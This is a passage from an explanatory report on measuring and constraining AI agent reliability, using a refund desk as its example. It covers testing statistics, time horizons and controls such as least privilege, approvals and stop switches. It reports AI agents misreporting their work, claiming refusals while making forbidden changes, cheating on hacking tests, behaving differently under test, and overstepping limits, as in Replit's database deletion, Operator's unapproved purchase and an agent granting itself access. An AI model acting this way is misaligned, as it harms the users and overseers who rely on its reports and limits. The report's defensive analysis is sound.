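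The last change is fault injection, making tools fail on purpose to see how the agent responds. Software between the agent and its tools makes 20% of calls fail, most commonly with timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests. An agent that copes well might try again or say that it couldn't finish, but one that copes badly might take a missing reply to mean that an order doesn't exist and tell the customer she never placed it.

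In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives, so roughly 2% of calls fail permanently, rather than 20%. This makes the test easier and may partly explain why most models score close to 1 on this metric.

A call that fails permanently never reaches the tool, so testing with such calls misses the most expensive case for a refund desk, in which the payment service pays but its confirmation gets lost. To test for this, the shop can let the refund go through in a copy of the payment system, suppress the reply and check whether the agent pays twice.

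### How many runs a claim needs

If an agent fails at a rate p, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any p that would produce a failure-free test less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

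| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Equivalent in the shop's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the shop's target for leaked addresses) | 3,000,000 | 25 years |

The table assumes no failures. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Requiring a test with no failures can also reject a decent agent. An agent that fails 1 request in 200 comfortably meets the shop's claim of 1 in 100, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The shop is better off planning a larger test that allows for a few failures.

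The rule also requires the runs to be independent draws from the requests the agent will really face. Three thousand runs of the same ten requests don't meet this condition. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten involves a gift card, in which case the second 90% agent, which always fails on gift-card orders, would pass every repeat. To support a claim about the agent's overall failure rate, the shop should run thousands of different requests sampled from its real traffic, once each.

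Repeating a test helps show whether an agent handles a particular dangerous request safely. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 business tasks, for 2,128 runs in all. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to find irreversible changes that the agent had no authority to make. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board to approve a change.

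No combination of model and task caused damage in every run. Among the 13 combinations that caused damage during development, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. The figure was 58% for a smaller set of five combinations, from models held back for the final test, but Khurdi considers five too few to confirm the first figure. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Rabanser and colleagues' procedure runs each task five times, but five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% on that task.

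Chance also distorts comparisons between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 programming problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The same configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. If a vendor's new version scores 66% and the old one scored 64%, the difference may be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding in the computers' arithmetic and the way servers process many requests together can still change a word. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens (short chunks of text), then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

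Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about 9 full runs of the test for each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Testing budgets are limited, so researchers have to choose between testing many tasks and repeating each task many times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each agent 52 times on one task, which shows a lot about how widely an agent's work can vary but little about other tasks.

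Fault injection can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test for small failure rates. Pan and colleagues classify it as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers expose a product to harsher conditions than customers would, so that failures appear sooner. Suppose the payment service's confirmation gets lost in 1 refund out of 500, and the shop wants to show that lost confirmations lead to double payment in fewer than 1 refund in 50,000. Ordinary testing would take 150,000 clean refunds. If the shop instead suppresses the confirmation every time, 300 clean refunds show that the agent pays twice in fewer than 1% of such cases, and 1% of 1 in 500 is 1 in 50,000. This works only if the shop knows how often confirmations really get lost and if the staged losses resemble real ones.

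### When the test itself is wrong

An agent can fail a test because the test itself is flawed. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton also notes that some tasks request actions that are impossible because the dates have passed.

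These flaws affect some metrics more than others. An agent that completes a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues restricted the test to the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency did not reliably improve. This fits the consistency formula, which gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time because of a bad answer key.

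Benchmark makers repair their tests. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has corrected its airline, retail and telecom tasks, largely because of outside audits. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in the command line, changed 28 tasks in May. In one of them, the instructions specified one database language but the tests required another. Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, so vendors should state the test version with their scores.

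The simulated customer can cause failures too. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, checks its simulated callers for mistakes such as withholding information the agent needs or repeating requests it has already fulfilled. Human customers make mistakes too. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with real people, and in 75% after the researchers removed failures they traced to the customer or the test environment. A shop should also separate out these failures in its own tests, but it can't exclude confused customers from its reliability claim, because its agent will have to serve them.

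Tests also differ in the evidence they use, and the agent's own account is the weakest kind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs and classed 36% as false successes, meaning the agent closed the case as if it had done the job. In retail the share was 47%. Reading the conversation is not enough either. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, so a grader who read only the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal.

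Checking the final records, as τ-bench does, catches both problems but misses rules broken along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate the policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore re-examined τ-bench runs with separate checks on what the agent did and what it told the customer about the policy. It calls a correct result reached by breaking the rules a "corrupt success". The shop also counts opening a stranger's record as a failure, and since this doesn't change the final balance, the shop needs a log of every look-up as well.

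At 10,000 requests a month, another AI model usually reads the logs. Rabanser and colleagues used one to find rule violations and list this among their study's limitations. An AI judge's mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of 10,000 requests, and the judge catches 90% of real violations but wrongly flags 2% of the other requests. It will flag 90 real violations and 198 false ones, for a measured violation rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If staff check random samples of the flagged and unflagged requests by hand, the shop can estimate both of the judge's error rates and correct the total.

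The model may also recognise that it is being tested. τ-bench's tasks are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Invented names and a customer who is plainly another language model are further clues. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents may look up the answers on benchmarks with web access. If an agent took more care in tests than with customers, all of these scores would be too high, and extra test runs would not reveal it. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from its own past requests, with the names changed, and running them in a copy of its real systems. It can then check a random sample of live cases by hand to see whether the failure rate matches the one in tests.

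## How reliable are today's agents?

The shop's target is at most 1 failure in 100 requests. The most accurate agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public scoreboard for the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, fails about 20 tasks in 100. Those tasks are harder than a typical refund, so the agent would probably do better at the shop, but 20 failures in 100 is far from the target.

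### Fifteen models, two sets of tasks

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and span about two years of releases, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of them on 165 GAIA tasks and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys, using one scaffold per benchmark. Each airline task accounts for almost four percentage points of the success rate on that benchmark.

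Newer models completed many more tasks but were only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. One explanation the researchers offer is that τ-bench's customer service tasks have a fixed structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended research tasks can go wrong in more ways.

The table shows four of the 15 agents.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Wording | Calibration | Discrimination | Tasks with no rule broken |
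|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reliability | 75% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 98% |
| Most accurate | 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 99% |
| Eighth in reliability | 62% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 94% |
| Lowest on both | 17% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 67% |

Across all 15 agents, success rates range from 17% to 80%, while reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of that difference comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that fails the same tasks every time scores high on consistency, which is probably why the least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. From the worst agent to the best, the share of failed tasks falls by about three-quarters, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls by a little more than half. Reliability lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores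 suggest.

The median outcome consistency is 0.70. An agent run five times on each task would get that score if one run had a different outcome from the other four on nearly half of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

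Rewording a request without changing its meaning still causes failures. Agents' scores for handling rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scores 0.84 and completes 75% of tasks as originally worded would complete about 63% of the reworded ones. Most agents coped better with broken tools than with rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but their test includes automatic retries, which make broken tools easier to handle. The rewording score matters more for a shop, because its customers all write in their own way.

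Agents' stated confidence has become more accurate, but it is still a poor guide to which tasks they got wrong. The agent with the highest reliability has a calibration score of 0.93, so its confidence is off by an average of 7 percentage points. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Its Brier score, which rewards both calibration and discrimination, is 0.81, lower than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

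Suppose the shop had staff review the 20% of requests on which the agent was least confident. If confidence scores follow bell curves, those requests would include about 42% of the failures of the most reliable agent, but only about 23% of the failures of the most accurate one. A random 20% of requests would include about 20% of either agent's failures.

In the airline tests, an AI judge looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of precise arithmetic in transactions. The shop can avoid many of these errors by having ordinary software calculate each refund from the order record.

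The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Still, the best compliance score on the tracker is 0.99. An agent that broke a rule in 1% of 10,000 monthly requests would commit 100 violations a month.

After first publishing its results, Princeton added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its tracker and found the same pattern. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker does not yet include Claude Opus 4.8 or later models, so it may understate what the best agents can do now.

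### Would a better model be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate work because current models are far from perfect, and two imperfect agents can be equally accurate but fail in very different ways. Others argue that separate work is unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence. But they expect models to remain imperfect, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

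The tracker partly supports the objection, as its six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores. Among those six, however, accuracy is a poor guide to reliability, since an agent that completes 67% of tasks has the same reliability score as one that completes 79%.

The reply about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a shop than for a research laboratory. Refunds don't get harder every year, so better models might eventually handle nearly all of them correctly. The shop would still have to measure how accurate its agent was, and whether it stayed as accurate when customers phrased their requests differently.

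Reliability as Rabanser and colleagues define it isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests names for a new product, for example, should give different answers each time. The researchers say companies can drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times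 faster than people do.

Agents' time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the chart with much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

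No shop would let an agent pay refunds if it got half of them wrong, and horizons are much shorter at 80% success. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% horizon to 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

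The 80% horizon has since risen roughly ninefold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. METR enlarged its task set in the meantime, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the rise is too large to dismiss. The rise doesn't contradict the Princeton results, because the 80% horizon shows how often an agent succeeds, not whether anyone can predict its failures.

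METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve from its 50% and 80% points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but that number shouldn't be taken literally. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, whereas *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The extrapolation still shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks agents can complete with 99% reliability.

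An 80% success rate also combines tasks the agent always completes with tasks it completes only sometimes. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely delegate the first third if it knew in advance which tasks they were.

The horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the others. Even with the larger set of tasks, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how the calculation handles human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in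 either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than agents' current level.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to limitations that METR itself lists: software scores the answers automatically, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks have a penalty for mistakes. Mistakes at a refund desk cost real money. METR's 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement, and agents did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the agents' designs useful.

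### Agents at work

Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the share of OpenAI researchers' tasks that agents complete without help. That share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A single overall success rate would hide these differences. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

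Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for faulty tools and for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from METR's results would give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

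Part of the gap comes from how people time the work. METR's testers are new to each task, as an outside contractor would be, while a company's own specialists know the systems and work faster, so the same job counts as a longer task on METR's scale. Naam reports estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. He takes the remaining gap as evidence that real work is messier than benchmarks. That seems right, but staff at the two companies also choose what to delegate, and they may give agents harder jobs as agents improve.

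These figures come from AI companies, where the users are experts and much of the work is research. Refund requests at a shop are shorter and more alike, which should make them easier for an agent, but customers are less likely than researchers to notice a wrong answer. Other companies appear to manage the risk by limiting how much agents do without a person. In the survey of 86 deployed systems cited earlier, about two-thirds ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

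### Agents that cheat

An agent can also score high by finding a way around the task. When Princeton audited its own GAIA tests, it found three ways for agents to reach the answers. Agents could open a folder with an input file that contained the correct answer. File names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. And in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. Princeton closed all three routes before publishing its final results. The audit also found errors that had lowered agents' scores, such as a missing software component that made them fail every task with an Excel file. A score depends on the scaffold and the test environment as well as on the model.

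The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often AI agents cheat in tests of hacking skills. It counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the test or takes an action the rules explicitly forbid. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. Another AI model read the full record of each run and labelled the violations. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some violations.

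All five leading models in the tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, they admitted doing something wrong less than half the time.

Hacking tests reward persistence in getting past obstacles, so the rates probably don't carry over to a support agent. But if the shop judged its agent by the share of requests it closes without help, the agent could similarly raise its score by falsely marking difficult requests as solved. Neither an accuracy figure nor a time horizon would expose this unless somebody checked the records. METR uses both software and people to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers examine those runs before METR settles the scores.

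### Why several agents can be less reliable than one

All of these measurements cover agents that work alone. Companies also build systems in which agents pass work to one another, and such a system can be less reliable than one would expect from its agents' individual scores.

Suppose the shop splits its refund desk among three agents. One reads the customer's message and writes a summary, another decides on the refund, and the last one pays it. If each is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, about 97% of refunds are correct. But that calculation leaves out failures in what one agent passes to the next. A customer might write that her kettle arrived cracked and that she has already received a replacement for the lid. If the summary mentions only the cracked kettle, the deciding agent approves a full $64 refund. That agent would pass a test on its own, because its decision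 is correct given what it read, but the shop still loses money.

Pan and colleagues list such compressed handovers among the ways that networks of agents fail. They also cite a theoretical result that explains why adding agents may not help. If a chain of agents receives no new information from outside, it can't do better than a single ideal decision-maker who has everything the chain started with, because each handover can only preserve or lose information. A second agent may therefore improve the result by looking up the delivery record, but it can't recover what the first agent's summary left out just by rereading that summary. Real models are far from ideal, so a second look at the same material can still catch a mistake.

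Passing work down a chain of agents can also weaken the limits on what they may do. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents delegated tasks through several layers, and in some of these hierarchies unauthorised actions became more common as the chain grew longer. This happened even when the agents completed more tasks, so a test that counted only completed tasks would make the longer chain look better. At the shop, the first agent might know that refunds stop at $200 but tell the next one only to "make sure this customer is happy". Unless the first agent passes on the limit or the software enforces it, the next agent may refund more than $200.

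Adding agents to check one another, the usual remedy, helps less when the agents are built on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on each refund and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three are wrong together in 8% of cases, perhaps because the model misreads a clause in the refund policy, the majority is wrong about 8.1% of the time, even though each agent's error rate is still 10%. The shop then pays for three agents that are together only slightly more reliable than one.

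The shop can't detect this by testing each agent separately, because the individual error rates are the same in both cases. It has to run all three on the same requests and count how often they are wrong together. If that happens often, a checker built on a different model may help, though different models can also make the same mistakes. For refunds, a short program that compares the amount with the order record is a better check, because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the policy.

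## What keeps an agent's actions within bounds?

The most dependable controls on an agent run outside the model, so they hold even when the model misjudges. For example, a program that compares a refund with the order record gives the same answer no matter how moving the customer's story is. Three products show what can happen without such controls.

### Three agents that overstepped

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that a code freeze was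 also in force, meaning that nobody was supposed to alter the software. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had the access it needed to delete live data, and no other software stopped it.

OpenAI's Operator lacked a dependable approval step. In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without his approval. OpenAI had trained Operator to request confirmation before buying anything, so the safeguard depended on the model doing so each time.

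In the 2026 case, which involves many agents, United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block outside AI agents it had not authorised. It had seen unintended purchases, account changes, exposed personal information and misuse of its frequent-flyer scheme, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, an account of a webinar by a company that promotes identity technology for agents. An airline in this position cannot reliably tell an agent from the customer whose login it uses, or find out what the customer allowed the agent to do.

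### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The shop first lists what its agent must do: read orders, pay refunds and email customers. It then provides tools for those jobs and removes all other access, including passwords left over from setup. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that an agent that meets an obstacle may find stray credentials and use them.

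The order system then has to check the agent's permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an imaginary support agent whose company checks them only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to reach account functions. From there the attacker moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

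Limiting an agent to what its current task requires is stricter than limiting it to what its job requires. While the shop's agent deals with the kettle, it needs only one customer's orders. If the order system returns only the records of the customer who has signed in, the agent cannot open the file of someone with the same name. But some honest customers will have to wait for staff, such as a woman whose husband placed the order from his own account.

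Least privilege alone would have been an awkward fix for Replit. It would have stopped the agent from destroying the live database, but a coding agent that can never change a database is not much use. The usual solution is to keep test and live systems separate. The agent works on a copy filled with invented records, and a separate process applies the finished change to the real database. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for proposing and applying a change, with the agent's changes going through the same review as a person's.

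After the deletion, Replit's chief executive promised automatic separation of test and live databases. Separation slows work down, and a copy never quite matches the original, so some bugs appear only with real data. Separation also gives little protection when a refund agent is in daily use, because the agent has to work on live records. The shop needs its test copy mainly to try out a new model or a new set of instructions.

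Access also depends on credentials, the strings of characters a program presents to show that it is allowed to act. Builders often give an agent a permanent key because that is the quickest way to get it working. NIST points out that such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who copies it from a log or settings file can use it too.

With a short-lived credential, the scaffold identifies itself to an issuing service before each refund and receives a token that allows, for example, one refund on one order in the next five minutes. The payment service checks the order, the action and the time before it pays, so a thief who finds the token an hour later can't use it.

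Some companies go further and keep credentials away from the agent altogether. A separate program, called a proxy, attaches them to the agent's outgoing requests. Thakker favours combining a proxy with short-lived credentials, but he has seen proxies go wrong. If the proxy attaches a credential to any request it receives, a hijacked agent can use that credential as easily as a healthy one can. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, nobody can tell from the logs which agent acted.

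Short-lived credentials would not have saved Lemkin's database, because Replit's agent had valid access at the time. They would have helped more at United, where a credential that expired after one booking would have kept an outside agent from coming back later to change the account. But they also make agents more fragile, because a long job can stall when its credential expires, and an outage at the issuing service takes down every agent that relies on it.

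### Limiting the damage

The shop's $200 limit caps each refund but not the total. At 10,000 requests a month, or about 333 a day, an agent that paid $200 on every request would give away about $67,000 in a day. Normally, if one request in five leads to a refund averaging $50, the shop pays out about $3,300 a day. A daily limit of $5,000 leaves some room above that and cuts the largest possible daily loss by more than 90%. The payment system has to track the total, because the shop may run many copies of the agent at once and none of them has a record of what the others have refunded.

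A tight limit will sometimes block legitimate payments. If a faulty batch of 300 kettles led to refunds of $64 each, the shop would owe $19,200, and the agent would hit its limit on the first day and have to stop until somebody raised it. A limit also wouldn't have stopped Operator's $31 purchase, since almost any shopper would set the limit higher than that.

Making actions reversible also limits damage. The shop can hold each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it before the money leaves, and it can mark a record as deleted for 30 days before erasing it. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also undid changes to the database. But the agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and at first he believed it. The rollback worked when he tried it. An undo function is much less useful if users can learn about it only from the agent that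 made the mistake.

Waiting periods annoy customers, and some actions cannot be undone. A shop can cancel a refund before sending it, but it cannot take back an email containing someone else's address.

### Approvals, fixed rules and a stop switch

Limits alone aren't enough for high-stakes or irreversible actions, so a person should approve them first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. At the shop, when the model writes a call for a $350 refund, the scaffold holds it. A staff member sees the amount, the order and the customer's complaint, taken from the shop's records rather than the model's summary. Her approval covers only that refund and expires at the end of the day. If the model then changes the amount, the refund needs a new approval.

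A hold like this would have stopped Operator from buying the eggs, but it is hard to build for a browser agent. Operator bought things by clicking on web pages, and software outside the model can't easily tell a click that pays from one that closes a pop-up. Whoever takes the payment can more easily require the customer's approval.

The approval also has to come from a person. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, argues in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button. For risky requests, he suggests requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key.

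Approvals take staff time, and they become less useful when they are frequent, as the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users suggests. NIST compares the problem to hackers sending someone login prompts until the person taps "allow" to make them stop. One remedy it mentions is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a sequence of actions in advance. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than individual actions.

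A rule-based check can run without human attention. The scaffold sends each tool call to an ordinary program, which looks up the facts itself and approves the call, rejects it or refers it to a person. For the kettle refund, it checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that the shop has not already refunded the item, and that the amount is no more than she paid. If she paid $48 with a discount code, the program rejects a $64 refund, whatever price the model used. At Replit, the equivalent would have been a database setting that blocked every deletion during the freeze and that the agent could not change.

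Vuppala came to favour checks in the application after a test of his team's assistant, which could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had attacked it. Vuppala's remedy is to have the application refuse such a call every time, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

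However, rules don't account for individual circumstances. A program that rejects claims after 90 days will turn away a customer whose kettle was lost in the post for most of that time. Rules also work best for agents with few tools. Thakker thinks a short list of forbidden commands is a reasonable first step for a coding agent, but there are dozens of ways to delete a file, and such a list will miss some. Listing the permitted commands is safer but limits what the agent can do.

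The five countries' agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. These checks add little if the agents all run on the same model.

The last control is a stop switch. It has to revoke the agent's credentials, block its tool calls, cancel any queued payments and pass waiting customers to staff, all without relying on the agent. The shop's agent handles about 14 requests an hour and pays about three refunds, so somebody who notices trouble within the hour can stop it after about three refunds. At Replit the switch would have come too late, because deleting a database takes moments. Staff are also reluctant to press a switch that shuts down the whole service. Separate switches let the shop turn off refunds while the agent keeps answering questions about deliveries.

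### Why an agent needs its own identity

These controls all depend on the shop knowing that it is dealing with an agent. Often it doesn't, because people share their passwords with agents. The webinar that discussed United's decision used an invented traveller, Sarah, who lends her frequent-flyer login to a household assistant so it can watch fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or a thief may have taken over the account. The airline can see only that somebody with Sarah's password redeemed the miles.

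When an agent logs in as the customer, the service can't give it a lower spending limit, require extra approval or block it without doing the same to the customer. The service's log also attributes everything the agent did to the customer, which makes a disputed charge harder to resolve. United responded by banning unauthorised agents. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible, which affects who pays when an agent causes a loss.

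Borrowed logins cause the same trouble inside companies. Thakker would give every agent its own identity and set its permissions according to whom it works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it runs under its own identity with permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one engineer also carries the engineer's identity on each request, and it can do only what both of them are allowed to do. The shop's refund agent is the first type because it serves every customer.

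Without such a rule, a person can use an agent to do things they don't have permission to do themselves. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking these actions.

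### Tying an action to a person

A delegation record documents what a user has allowed an agent to do, whereas a login only establishes who the user is. Vuppala gives the example of an invented employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for access to a client's usage dashboard. The assistant finds the dashboard, checks that she is allowed to request access and shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access.

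The record expires if nobody uses it, and the receiving system accepts it only once. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. If a reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same method would prevent duplicate refunds when the shop's payment confirmations get lost, because the payment service could recognise a repeated refund and decline to pay twice. When an approver agrees, a separate service grants the access using the details in the record, not anything the agent wrote.

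For the kettle, the record would name the customer's shopping agent, her account, the order and the one permitted action, which is requesting a refund of up to $64. The World Bank wants public services to record more, including who granted the authority, how long it lasts and whether the agent may pass it on, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The bank's specialist rated existing systems as strong at confirming who approved an action but only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. She said the means of confirming that a particular action falls within an agent's authority were still "to be built".

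NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to describe what a complete system would contain. On 27 October, Booth and colleagues at NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The tenets grew out of a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses.

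NIST's principles start with the agent's identity, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it serves, and an investigator can trace the agent back to whoever launched it. A shop's payment log, for example, would show "refund agent 3, started by the support team" instead of a shared staff account.

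The tenets also call for an agent to have as little access as possible, for a limited time and in a form the company can withdraw, and for people to step in as the stakes rise. These requirements match the controls above: a token for one refund, a switch that cancels it, and a staff member for large claims.

The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The model can propose any refund, but a separate component that it cannot influence approves or rejects the refund, and should do so by fixed rules. Finally, the system records the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't edit.

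NIST intends companies to use the tenets together. For example, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation records, least privilege, the separation of permission from decision, and fixed access rules. How strictly a company applies the tenets should depend on the risk of the agent's transactions, where the agent runs, and what data and tools it can use.

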